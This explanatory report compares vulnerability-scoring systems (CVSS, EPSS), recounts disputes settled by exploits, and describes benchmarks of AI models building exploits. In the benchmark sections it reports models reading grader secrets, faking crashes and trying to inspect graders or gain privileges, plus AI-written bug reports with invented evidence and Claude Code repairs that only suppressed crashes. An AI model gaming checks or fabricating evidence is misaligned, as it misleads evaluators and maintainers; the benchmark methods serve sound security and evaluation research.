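In the raw data, Symantec had seen attacks on only 4.8 percent of flaws with a public PoC, compared with between 2 and 3 percent of all flaws. The 42 percent for public PoCs is much higher because a case-control study includes far more attacked flaws than a random sample would. The matching also removes many flaws in obscure software that Symantec's customers may never have installed. The 4.8 percent is therefore closer to the chance that a randomly chosen flaw with a public PoC will be attacked. The 42 percent is still useful for comparing one rule with another.

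In the study, the best threshold for CVSS alone flagged near 80 percent of the attacked flaws (its sensitivity), but also nearly 70 percent of the flaws with no recorded attack (a specificity of just over 30 percent). A high score was therefore only about 1.1 times as likely for an attacked flaw as for one with no recorded attack, a likelihood ratio of 0.80 divided by 0.70. If a flaw has an estimated 5 percent chance of attack before its score is considered, a high score raises the estimate to between 5 and 6 percent, and a low score lowers it to a little over 3 percent.

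A ready exploit was clearly better evidence of an attack than a high score, but partly for reasons unrelated to technical difficulty. An exploit in a criminal's kit shows that the flaw can be exploited and that someone expects to make money from it, while a researcher's PoC shows only that the flaw is real. This may be why PoCs were much weaker evidence of an attack than kits. Exploit kits also mostly attacked ordinary people's computers, the kind Symantec's products protected, so Symantec was especially likely to notice those attacks. The study predates CVSS 3, so its figures apply to the version 2 formula.

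### Forecasting attacks from past attacks

The weights in CVSS come from experts' opinions, while those in EPSS, the forecasting system, come from data on earlier attacks. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the facts EPSS uses about each CVE: the vendor, the flaw's age, keywords in its description, its CVSS answers, mentions online and publicly available exploit code. The developers combine these with records of exploitation attempts from sensors on real networks, and train a machine-learning model to find which combinations of facts tend to go with attempts. Each day the model uses the latest facts to update its 30-day estimate for every CVE.

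The estimated chance that a flaw will be exploited can rise sharply after someone publishes an exploit, even though the flaw's severity hasn't changed. Hellsten and colleagues describe an earlier study by Tan and colleagues of about 132,000 CVSS severity scores and 270,000 EPSS forecast records, which found no clear correlation between the two. The study also found that the EPSS forecast changed for an average of 677 CVEs each day.

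The estimates can look reassuringly small because they cover only 30 days. Hellsten and colleagues converted them to a full year by assuming that the 30-day probability stays constant, an assumption they call naive. On that basis, a 1 percent estimate for 30 days becomes about 11.5 percent for a year (1 − 0.99^(365/30) ≈ 0.115).

CERT/CC published a critique of how version 2 of EPSS, from 2022, defines its terms. Its author had taken part since 2020 in a group at FIRST (the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams) that works to improve EPSS. As far as the author could tell, "exploited in the wild" meant that an intrusion detection system had recognised an attempt to exploit a CVE over the network, and that the system belonged to a customer of one of two security companies that shared data. Such a system recognises an attack by its signature, a pattern that somebody has to write in advance.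 Only about 10 percent of CVEs had a signature, so these sensors could not have recorded attacks on the other 90 percent.

The forecasts are therefore most useful to organisations that resemble the two companies' customers. CERT/CC guessed that those customers were mainly mid-sized, English-speaking businesses in North America with ordinary office networks. EPSS fairly consistently gave low estimates to flaws that CERT/CC knew attackers were exploiting in internet-connected devices. Hellsten and colleagues also found very low estimates for flaws in electricity substation equipment. They suggest that criminals struggle to make money from attacking such equipment, but a government preparing for sabotage would have different motives.

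CERT/CC also objected that outsiders could not check the model. Only a few people had access to the code and data, and even members of the group at FIRST generally did not. The developers have published their general methods and performance figures, and anyone can download past estimates and compare them with later events.

Version 5 of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, published by Empirical Security, which trains the model and sells support for it, reports a 23 percent improvement over version 4. Version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633 on a measure that rewards a model for ranking exploited flaws above others. A perfect ranking would score 1, and random guessing about 0.025. The 23 percent is the relative increase in this score and doesn't mean that defenders would catch 23 percent more attacks. The company credits better modelling, better detection of published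 exploit code and recalibrated probabilities. The published comparison covers a single date, 4 May 2026.

### Forecasts checked against the KEV catalog

Koscinski and colleagues checked EPSS against the KEV catalog, the US government's list of exploited flaws. For each of the catalog's 1,226 entries, they found the highest EPSS estimate from the start of any month between May 2021 and December 2024, excluding estimates made after the flaw joined the catalog. Only 244 entries (19.9 percent) had reached 0.5, and 8.3 percent had reached 0.9. Another 22.4 percent had no estimate from before they joined the catalog. They conclude that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor of exploitation.

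The missing estimates limit EPSS's usefulness to defenders. Some flaws become public only because attackers are already using them, and EPSS can't forecast an attack on a flaw that has no CVE yet. Monthly snapshots would also miss a flaw that got its CVE on the 5th of a month and entered the catalog on the 25th.

The 19.9 percent figure is weaker evidence against EPSS than it looks, because even perfect forecasts could produce a similar result. Suppose that 1,000 flaws each have a 60 percent chance of attack and another 100,000 each have a 1 percent chance. Attackers would use about 600 of the high-risk flaws and about 1,000 of the low-risk ones, so most attacked flaws would have an estimate of 1 percent even though every estimate was correct. A defender with limited time mainly needs to know whether the flaws with the highest estimates are attacked much more often than the rest. Koscinski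 and colleagues could not answer this from the KEV catalog alone, because it contains only exploited flaws.

The researchers also compared CVSS and EPSS on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024, of which 13 were in the KEV catalog. CVSS scored 12 of the 13 at 7 or above. EPSS rated nine of the 13 below 0.1 and only one high, and had not yet scored the other three. But more than half of all 600 flaws scored at least 7 on CVSS, so the likelihood ratio of such a score was below 2. When the researchers tried to list the top 20 flaws by CVSS, ties expanded the list to 198.

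Martinuz and Ceravolo designed a comparison that avoids several of these problems. They imagined a security team that can examine only 5 percent of new CVEs and must choose them 30 days after publication, using only the information available that day. One version of the team picks the flaws with the highest CVSS scores, and another picks those with the highest EPSS estimates. Martinuz and Ceravolo then checked which flaws joined the KEV catalog over the next 180 days.

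| | Published March–December 2025 | Published January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs to choose from | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| CVEs the team could examine | 1,919 | 758 |
| CVEs later added to the KEV catalog | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, on the EPSS list | 16 | 3 |
| Of these, on the CVSS list | 5 | 4 |
| Possible range for CVSS with other tie-breaking | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |
| Of these, on neither list | 21 | 6 |

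A random 5 percent of the 2025 flaws would have included two of the 40 later KEV entries on average. The CVSS list included about two and a half times that many, and the EPSS list eight times. But only 16 of the 1,919 flaws on the EPSS list, or about one in 120, entered the KEV catalog in the period. The two lists shared only 268 flaws.

In early 2026, CVSS had 4 correct picks to EPSS's 3, but this lead depended on the rule for breaking ties. Only 169 flaws scored above 9.8, leaving 589 places on the CVSS list for the 1,434 flaws tied at 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo had decided beforehand to take the earliest published first, so flaws published by 11 February filled those places. These included three of the four tied flaws that later joined the KEV catalog. A random choice among the tied flaws would have given CVSS 2.6 correct picks on average, slightly fewer than EPSS. In the 2025 data, tie-breaking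 filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list, but even the best possible choice would have given CVSS only 9 correct picks, compared with 16 for EPSS.

The result also depends on who assigned the scores. Most came from organisations other than NIST, such as software vendors. When Martinuz and Ceravolo ignored those scores, the number of correct CVSS picks dropped from 5 to 1 in 2025 and from 4 to 0 in early 2026. One flaw, CVE-2025-68613, was on the CVSS list a week after publication because another organisation had scored it 9.9. By day 30 NIST had scored it 8.8, which took precedence over the earlier score and removed the flaw from the list. Over the same three weeks its EPSS estimate rose from 3.5 to 63.8 percent, and it joined the KEV catalog in March 2026. A disagreement over Scope alone can produce this gap in scores. If an attack needs an ordinary user account and is otherwise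 as bad as possible, the CVSS formula gives 9.9 when Scope changes and 8.8 when it doesn't.

Comparing the scores 30 days after a flaw is published leaves out the flaws that attackers used soonest. By then, 92 of the 2025 flaws were in the KEV catalog, and 40 were added later. Martinuz and Ceravolo therefore repeated the comparison at seven days after each flaw's publication. For 2025, EPSS picked out 23 of the 60 flaws added later, and CVSS picked out 14. For early 2026, EPSS picked out 6 of 16, and CVSS picked out 5.

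### Why the results conflict

These studies define an attack differently. Allodi and Massacci used attacks in Symantec's records, while Koscinski and colleagues and Martinuz and Ceravolo used entries in the KEV catalog. EPSS forecasts activity that its data providers observe within 30 days. Some of these outcomes can be much more common than others. The random-guess score of 0.025 reported for EPSS would, on a common measure of this type, mean that about 2.5 percent of CVEs count as exploited. In the 2025 data of Martinuz and Ceravolo, only 0.1 percent of flaws entered the KEV catalog during the test. A model that predicts the more common outcome well may be much worse at predicting the rarer one.

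A flaw can have a low EPSS estimate and still be in the KEV catalog, or have a high estimate and be missing from it. According to CERT/CC, neither source has to be wrong in these cases, because attackers may use different methods against US government agencies than against the companies whose sensors supply data to EPSS.

The dates in the KEV catalog are also a problem because they record when the government listed a flaw, which may be long after attacks began. An EPSS estimate that rose after the first attacks but before the listing would look like a successful forecast. A low estimate made after the attacks had stopped could be correct even if the flaw was listed soon afterwards.

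The studies also used different versions of EPSS and different sets of flaws. Koscinski and colleagues used estimates from before version 4, and their direct comparison with CVSS covered only Microsoft products. Martinuz and Ceravolo tested version 4 on new CVEs from all vendors. The researchers also judged the forecasts by different criteria. An estimate of 0.2 fails a test that requires 0.5, but it might easily put a flaw among the top 5 percent. With only 11 later KEV entries in early 2026, a difference of a couple of flaws would have changed which system performed better.

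All of these comparisons miss attacks that nobody observed. Suppose attackers use 100 flaws but sensors can recognise attacks on only 10 of them. A list of exactly those 100 flaws would appear wrong 90 percent of the time. The gaps are also not random, because security companies have reason to write signatures for popular software on their customers' networks. A model trained on their records may therefore partly predict which attacks the sensors can recognise. Testing it against similar records would then overstate its accuracy.

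Defenders' behaviour may make severity scores look like worse predictors of attacks than they are. If organisations rush to repair flaws that score 9.8, attackers have fewer targets and may move on to something else. The high score would then count as a false alarm, even though it had helped to prevent an attack. These studies cannot measure how often this happens, because they compare scores only with recorded attacks.

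### What CVSS was meant to measure

Defenders of CVSS can reply that it was never meant to predict attacks. The version 3.1 user guide from FIRST, which owns the system, has a section called "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk". According to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, the base score describes characteristics of a flaw that stay constant over time, and assumes the reasonable worst case. Criminals' interest in a flaw can change, so the base score does not include it.

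The standard also includes optional adjustments that many organisations ignore. The Temporal score can lower the base score if no working exploit exists, and the Environmental score reflects how important the affected system is to its owner. CERT/CC thinks that using all three scores properly is probably better than using EPSS alone. But only 55 percent of participants in Wunder and colleagues' survey used the optional scores at work, while 59 percent said they used CVSS to decide which vulnerabilities to deal with first. The poor results in the studies of attacks are therefore mostly evidence against using the base score alone to set priorities.

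Severity also matters because some attacks do more damage than others. These studies don't capture that difference, since they count every attacked flaw equally. If one flaw has a 1 percent chance of causing 10 million dollars of damage and another has a 10 percent chance of causing 100,000 dollars, the expected losses are 100,000 and 10,000 dollars. A defender who went by likelihood alone would repair the second flaw first, even though its expected loss is a tenth as large. The base score may not help with this choice, because two flaws that allow a complete takeover over the internet can both score 9.8, even if one is on a photo-sharing site and the other is on a hospital's patient-record server.

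## When the security field demanded working proof

Severity scores and forecasts help defenders sort thousands of flaws, but they rarely settle an argument over a single one. Vendors have often doubted that a flaw could do real harm until somebody exploited it, and researchers have sometimes built exploits mainly to end the argument.

### L0pht and Windows passwords

L0pht was a Boston hacker group that published security research in the 1990s. Its website quoted Microsoft as saying "That vulnerability is completely theoretical", followed by the group's own slogan, "Making the theoretical practical since 1992". Nobody has confirmed which vulnerability the quotation was about. One former member thought it was a weakness in the passwords of Windows NT, Microsoft's system for business networks.

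L0pht's dispute over Windows NT passwords is better documented. CMP Media's *Boston Hackers Post on Web Site Easy-to-Use Program* (1997) reported that in April 1997 the group released a program that it said could help steal every password on a Windows NT network. The group claimed that the program, called L0phtCrack, displayed the passwords as plain text, according to *Hackers keep the heat on Windows NT security* (Lange, 1997). That July, in *Windows NT rantings from the L0pht* (1997), the group ridiculed a magazine article that had said breaking the passwords would take about 5,000 years.

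An estimate like that depends on a guess about the attacker's method. With L0phtCrack, the owner of a network could run a test instead of guessing. So could anyone who wanted to break into the network, because the program was free to download.

### Heartbleed

Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. An attacker could make a vulnerable server send back up to 64 kilobytes of its memory at a time. The National Vulnerability Database gave the flaw 5.0 out of 10 under version 2 of CVSS, because the formula counted only a partial loss of secrecy and no damage to data or service.

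The harm from the leak depended on what the memory contained. Passwords were clearly at risk. The worst possibility was that a thief would get a website's private key, the secret it uses to prove its identity, and could then impersonate the site.

The internet company Cloudflare had an early warning and patched its servers before the public announcement. It then spent much of the next 12 days trying to steal a key from a test server. Its engineers searched gigabytes of leaked data without finding one, and their analysis of how the server arranged its memory suggested that they never would. Cloudflare's *Answering the Critical Question* (2014) called stealing keys from most servers of this type "at least extremely hard and, likely, impossible". The company acknowledged that its failure was not proof, so it put a vulnerable server online and invited the public to try.

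The software engineer Fedor Indutny sent in the key about nine hours later, after at least 2.5 million requests to the server. Ilkka Mattila, of Finland's national cyber security centre, followed within the hour after only about 100,000. Sullivan reports in *The Results of the CloudFlare Challenge* that two more people had succeeded by the next morning, and that a reboot of the server may have left the key accessible. Cloudflare had considered that possibility beforehand but could not make it happen in its own tests.

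The company's engineers were competent and had 12 days, but they all worked from the same theory of where the key would be. Their failure was therefore weaker evidence than their effort suggested.

The proof also led Cloudflare to advise everyone to replace their keys and revoke the certificates that vouch for them. Before the challenge, Cloudflare had begun replacing its own keys as a precaution, but it worried that if every website revoked its certificates, the load could overwhelm the system that handles them.

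### One misplaced byte

In July 2014, Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, reported a flaw in glibc, a library that most Linux programs use. The flaw made glibc write a single zero byte just outside the memory it had set aside. McAllister (2014), who entered the flaw in the bug tracker of the Linux company Red Hat on 14 July, noted that it might let an ordinary user run code with full control of the machine.

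Many people doubted that the glibc bug could be exploited, because glibc had defences against that kind of memory error. Six weeks later Ormandy (2014), in *CVE-2014-5119 glibc __gconv_translit_find() exploit*, complained that the issue had been "largely dismissed and downgraded in severity", and published a working exploit.

Project Zero had first made the idea work on a practice program. Ormandy's colleague Chris Evans then attacked a real one, which was much harder. According to Evans (2014), the finished exploit gave an ordinary user full control of a computer running a 32-bit version of Fedora Linux. It failed about one time in eight, but rerunning it took only seconds.

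Ormandy published the exploit on 25 August. The next day Weimer (2014) disabled the faulty function in glibc, noting that it had "never worked correctly". The exploit probably sped up the fix, although the timing alone can't rule out that the fix was already under way.

The exploit did not work everywhere. Evans had chosen a 32-bit system to make the job easier, and Ubuntu's *CVE-2014-5119* (2014) records that a small difference in set-up made the exploit harmless on most versions of Ubuntu, another kind of Linux. Ubuntu's security team still raised the flaw's severity rating from medium, because it thought there were probably other ways to exploit it. The demonstration had removed the main reason for the lower rating, the belief that such a small error could no longer be exploited.

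Evans wrote that the purpose of this effort was to stop the industry "quibbling" about whether a given bug might be exploitable. Confident statements that a bug could not be exploited had often turned out to be wrong, and the time spent arguing would have been better spent shipping fixes. Evans did not conclude that researchers should always have to prove that a bug is exploitable.

### Bug bounties and the curl project

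Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders who report flaws, and some pay more for better proof. Google's programme for its Chrome browser, for example, has offered much more for a report with a working exploit than for one that shows only a memory error. The company then learns how serious the flaw is without doing the work itself. But someone who finds a serious flaw and lacks the time or skill to exploit it earns less for reporting it.

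If a programme accepts reports without solid proof, its staff have to work out which ones are true. In 2025, seven experienced maintainers did this for curl, the data-transfer library. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that they were getting three or four reports a week and that each took between hours and days to assess.

By then many of the reports were AI-written and false. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one that appeared to include evidence, including a crash and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The crash did not happen, the debugger output was invented, and the function that supposedly contained the flaw did not exist. Requiring proof would not have stopped this report unless someone had also run the proof.

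Stenberg tried other remedies before curl ended its bounty at the start of February 2026. The news site LWN reports that a form asking people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

The false reports then largely disappeared. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) says that by April, reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and maintainers were confirming 15 to 16 percent of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI-written reports became common. It is hard to say how much the end of the payments contributed, because the AI tools were improving at the same time. By October, Stenberg was describing AI-assisted reports as "typically accurate and correct" (*ignore the slop*, 2026).

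Accurate reports caused a different problem. In November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, notes that they came with reproducers, meaning files or programs that make the reported behaviour happen again. The maintainers' verdicts were as follows:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
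| Ordinary bug with no security importance | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a proposed fix that would have created a vulnerability | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something that needed repair, but only 11 percent identified a vulnerability. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. The project had recently raised its threshold for calling a bug a low-severity vulnerability, which also lowered the share. Even with the reproducers, the maintainers still had to judge whether each bug mattered to security.

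This judging takes so much time that curl changed its rules. Since 26 October 2026, it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them, and it handles only the more serious ones in private. According to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), more than 90 percent of submissions over the last few years quickly turned out to be below high severity.

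Even with this many reports, good tools still missed some flaws. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had found nothing further in curl. The security company AISLE then ran its own system, which produced 29 reports. Six became CVEs, according to the company's account, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026).

### The AI Cyber Challenge

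DARPA, the US military's research agency, required proof in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), to score for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it. A crash was enough, so the systems did not have to build working exploits.

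The organisers could check such inputs automatically, which mattered in the final because seven systems ran on their own for about 143 hours. Together the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially reported 18 of these, and a later analysis, *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), counted 25.

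The scoring rules gave one or two points for a triggering input and three to six for a successful repair, because a repair saves developers more work.

In the semifinal, a system had to trigger a flaw itself before it could score for repairing it. Zhang and colleagues call this a design mistake because it penalised systems that were good at repairing flaws but weak at finding them. For the final, the organisers tested every repair against the triggering inputs from all the teams. Three of the seven systems could attempt repairs without a triggering input, which is useful for flaws that are easy to spot in the code but hard to trigger. In one program the same flaw appeared in five places, and some systems repaired instances they had never managed to trigger.

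Real proofs could also fail the check. One planted flaw crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some teams' systems ran it once, detected no crash, and discarded a valid proof.

Triggering inputs did not help show that a suspected flaw was harmless. The organisers gave the systems 13 warnings like those from conventional code-scanning tools, 8 of them real and 5 false. Three systems judged each warning mainly by whether they had an input that matched it. They could confirm a real flaw this way but could not declare a warning false, and one of them wrongly confirmed two false warnings. Two other systems had a language model judge the warnings and got 10 and 9 of the 13 right, only slightly better than the 8 they would have got by calling every warning real.

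A repair can be wrong even if the triggering input no longer works. When Zhang and colleagues tried Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on the planted flaws, 53 of its repairs passed every automatic check, but experts who read them found that 20 were wrong. Some only suppressed the crash, and others changed what the program did.

### False proofs of React2Shell

React2Shell was a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, that let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. It had the maximum severity score of 10. Lachlan Davidson, who discovered it, reported it privately on 29 November 2025. The developers announced it and released a patch on 3 December.

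Supposed proofs of concept spread within hours. Many worked only on websites whose developers had deliberately given visitors access to dangerous functions, which would be unsafe even without the flaw. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, warned that these could produce false negatives, because a defender who saw one fail on a vulnerable server might conclude that the server was safe. Some publications and vulnerability databases had already repeated these faulty proofs of concept.

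A genuine proof of concept was circulating about 30 hours after the announcement. VulnCheck reviews public exploits by hand, and by noon on 10 December it had accepted 128 exploits for this flaw on the code-sharing site GitHub and rejected 127. In *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub*, Baines describes the first wave as almost entirely useless and AI-generated. The near-even split therefore overstates the quality of the exploits available on the first day, when defenders most needed a reliable test.

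Amazon's cloud business also saw many attackers trying public exploits that don't work in realistic conditions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers*. But a defender who relies on a false exploit may lose more than an attacker. Security teams base attack signatures on published exploits, and h0wdy and hrbrmstr had warned in *The PoC Pollution Problem* in July 2025 that broken AI-written exploits waste these teams' time and leave them with blind spots.

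Tests that looked for the flaw without exploiting it had the opposite problem. Good scanners could find websites running an unpatched version, but some hosting companies had added protections that blocked the attack. Davidson suspected that many of the scan-based reports sent to bounty programmes were false positives.

### When proof costs more than a repair

A demand for proof is easiest to justify when acting on a false claim would waste a lot of work. Replacing the keys of a large part of the web was a big job, so it made sense to find out whether anyone could steal them. Insisting on a working exploit before fixing the glibc flaw would have demanded more work than the fix itself. The fix disabled a function that had never worked, while the proof took weeks of argument and the labour of some of the world's best exploit writers.

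Stenberg says that at curl, too, the repair is usually quick once the maintainers have confirmed a vulnerability, and the assessment takes most of the time. A project could save effort by fixing plausible bugs without deciding whether each is a vulnerability. But the label matters to users, who have limited time to install updates and need to know which are urgent.

Demanding proof also causes delay, and a flaw stays open while people argue about it. Some flaws may never get a proof, because the person who noticed them has no reason to spend weeks on an exploit. A project that ignores unproved reports would leave these flaws open to an attacker who does have a reason to build one. AI reduces this problem by making exploits easier to build, but maintainers still have to check them.

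Publishing a proof also helps attackers, because less capable ones can use a published exploit without understanding it. *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), by the security company Rapid7, reports that the company confirmed on the afternoon of 4 December that a working React2Shell exploit was public, and that the flaw was in the KEV catalog by the next morning. Publication may not have caused the attacks, since capable attackers could have worked out an exploit from the patch. Davidson held back his own exploits to give people time to patch, and released them only when somebody else's was already in circulation.

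## Tests that count working exploits built by AI models

Curl's maintainers can read each proof they receive and argue about what it shows. Researchers who test AI models have thousands of attempts to check, so they decide beforehand what counts as a working exploit and use software for most of the checking.

On 27 November 2026, the Chinese security team MopMonk AI released MopMonk-DS-1.0-Preview, a model based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It scored 211 on ExploitGym, the collection of 898 real vulnerabilities, according to 机器之心's *国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！跨越从发现到利用漏洞的天堑* (2026). That put it in the leaderboard's top seven, nearly 60 percent above the DeepSeek model it is based on. The best published result in May was Mythos Preview's 157. The two scores are comparable only if both models had the same time limit, faced the same defences and were judged by the same rule for what counts. MopMonk's reported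 pass rate of 24.3 percent may point to a difference, since 211 is 23.5 percent of 898.

In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on ExploitGym and on ExploitBench, the test built around the V8 engine. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, against 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5. That score measures finding flaws, which is a poor substitute for counting exploits. When Opus 5 came out in July, SecurityWeek reported that in Anthropic's own test it nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but remained well behind at exploiting them.

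### From crashing a program to running code

In CyberGym, the older collection of 1,507 vulnerabilities, a model only has to crash the vulnerable program. Lee and Brumley put the best result in CyberGym's original paper at 20 percent. LLM Stats, a site that tracks scores, lists Mythos Preview at 83.1 percent, GPT-5.5 at 81.8 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.8. The size of the rise is uncertain. Tech Jacks Solutions points out that the paper's results came from a sample of 300 tasks, while Mythos Preview attempted all 1,507. Tech Jacks Solutions also gives a lower score for Opus 4.8, 67 percent.

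Epoch AI explains that many of the tests people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were nearly saturated, with scores close to the maximum, which made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. The gap became obvious when ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out in May 2026. In both, the model starts from a known flaw and tries to get as far as running code that the software should not allow.

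### ExploitBench

For each of its 41 flaws in V8, ExploitBench gives the model the vulnerable source code, the patch and a short description. The model then has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limit turns because a limit on money or hours would penalise models whose providers charge more or respond slowly. The model can submit any number of attempts and keeps credit for whatever each one achieves. It gets three separate runs at each flaw, and a capability counts if it appears in any run.

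The 16 checks fall into five tiers, with tier 5 the lowest. V8 has a sandbox, a walled-off area of memory that should stop a flaw in the engine from endangering the rest of the program. Escaping this sandbox is the main obstacle to moving from tier 3 to tier 2. The last three columns show the number of flaws on which each model reached each tier in the baseline variant.

| Tier | What the model achieved | How software checks it | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
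|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reached the flawed code | A record of which lines ran | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| 4 | Triggered the flaw | The vulnerable and repaired versions behave differently | 37 | 27 | 5 |
| 3 | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Correct responses to random challenges | 35 | 13 | 0 |
| 2 | Gained information or control outside the sandbox | Correct responses to random challenges | 21 | 2 | 0 |
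| 1 | Ran its own code | A fresh random value appears where only the model's code could have put it | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Results at the lowest level of the ladder are nearly meaningless, because the patch shows the model where the flawed code is, and some patches include a test that triggers the flaw. Differences between the models appear at the sandbox level.

Lee and Brumley put much of their effort into preventing credit for exploits that don't exist. In early prototypes, a model could read the grader's secrets from the disk or make the program exit in a way that looked like a crash. The final version closes both loopholes. It also runs each submission three times with the contents of memory rearranged, and gives credit for controlling the program only if all three runs succeed. Models submitted 429 files containing a fixed memory address that they had seen or guessed, and none earned credit.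 In 19 other cases, models tried to inspect the grader or obtain extra privileges, and the system blocked them.

The three-out-of-three rule can also reject real exploits that work only some of the time. The glibc exploit that Chris Evans wrote in 2014 failed about one time in eight. An exploit that reliable would pass all three rounds only about 67 percent of the time (0.875³), although its failures would matter little to an attacker who can run it again. Because a model can resubmit, the rule probably excludes few exploits of that quality, but it may exclude many less reliable ones.

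### When the score rises and the exploits fall

In ExploitBench's second variant, called nudged, the software sends the model extra messages during the run, urging it to submit what it has, wrap up when its turns are running out, or continue if it stops early. Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 of the 16 capabilities with nudges and 9.55 without them, according to The Decoder. But it ran its own code on 16 flaws with nudges and 18 without. An evaluator would therefore conclude that nudging helped if they went by the average and hurt if they counted exploits, though both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

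Mythos Preview's best-known result is 21 of 41 flaws exploited. Cheng and colleagues count a flaw if the model exploited it in either variant. If all three figures come from the same trials, the model exploited 13 flaws in both variants, 5 only without nudges and 3 only with them. No other model ran its own code in either variant.

In the paper's figures, GPT-5.5 reached tier 3 on 22 flaws when nudged, but produced no exploit. Through Codex, OpenAI's command-line tool, it reached tier 3 on only 20 flaws but produced its only exploit. The public leaderboard showed two successes for GPT-5.5 by the time Cheng and colleagues wrote, a week after the paper came out. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) uses the same 41 flaws to test what happens when models continue past the point where they would normally stop.

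OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol is competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens. If that comparison is based on average capabilities, one model may still have built many more working exploits than the other.

### Captured flags and intended flaws

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, with 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has two hours and one attempt per flaw. To succeed, it must retrieve a flag, a secret that can be read only by breaking in.

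A model can capture the flag without using the intended flaw, because old software often has others. Another AI model therefore reads the record of each successful run and decides whether the exploit relied on the intended flaw. It also has to reject runs that merely reproduced a known public exploit.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes through the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 |
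| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 8 percent in flags and by 31 percent in intended successes. It improves on Opus 4.6 about sixfold in flags and tenfold in intended successes. Nobody disputes that the code ran in all of these cases, so which count to use depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

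A software vendor who wants to know how serious a flaw is should use the stricter column. For judging how dangerous a model is, I think the flags are often the better measure, because an attacker doesn't care which flaw gave access. When Wang and colleagues read the records, they usually found that the model had noticed a nearby flaw that was easier to exploit. Less often, it had judged the assigned flaw unusable and looked for a new one. Both arguably show more ability than the task required. The exception is a run in which the model remembered an old flaw from its training data, which would be weaker evidence of how it would do against up-to-date software.

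The judge makes mistakes, but probably too few to change the ranking. Wang and colleagues compared two AI judges with human experts on 58 runs. The judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time. The judge based on Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 runs that had used an unrelated flaw. Both judges assessed most results, and people settled disagreements, but only the Opus-based judge assessed Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. If it made errors at the same rate on those models' runs, Mythos Preview's count should be about 152 instead of 157. The audit was too small to rule out an error rate of 24 percent, which would lower the count to about 135, still ahead of GPT-5.5.

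It is not known how many of the 898 flaws can be exploited. Some have no known working exploit and may be impossible to exploit. Mythos Preview solved 157, or 17 percent of all the tasks. All the models together, counting some longer runs, solved 239, and 157 is 66 percent of those. The true share of exploitable flaws that Mythos Preview solved is somewhere between 17 and 66 percent, since flaws beyond the 239 may also be exploitable.

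A model may also fail for reasons unrelated to skill. GPT-5.4 refused to continue on safety grounds 36 times. Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6, and according to the records, it often gave up early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable.

### Patches for Firefox and Windows

Attackers can study a newly published patch to learn what it fixes, then attack people who haven't installed it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models can do this, using 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel. The models had no source code for the Windows kernel.

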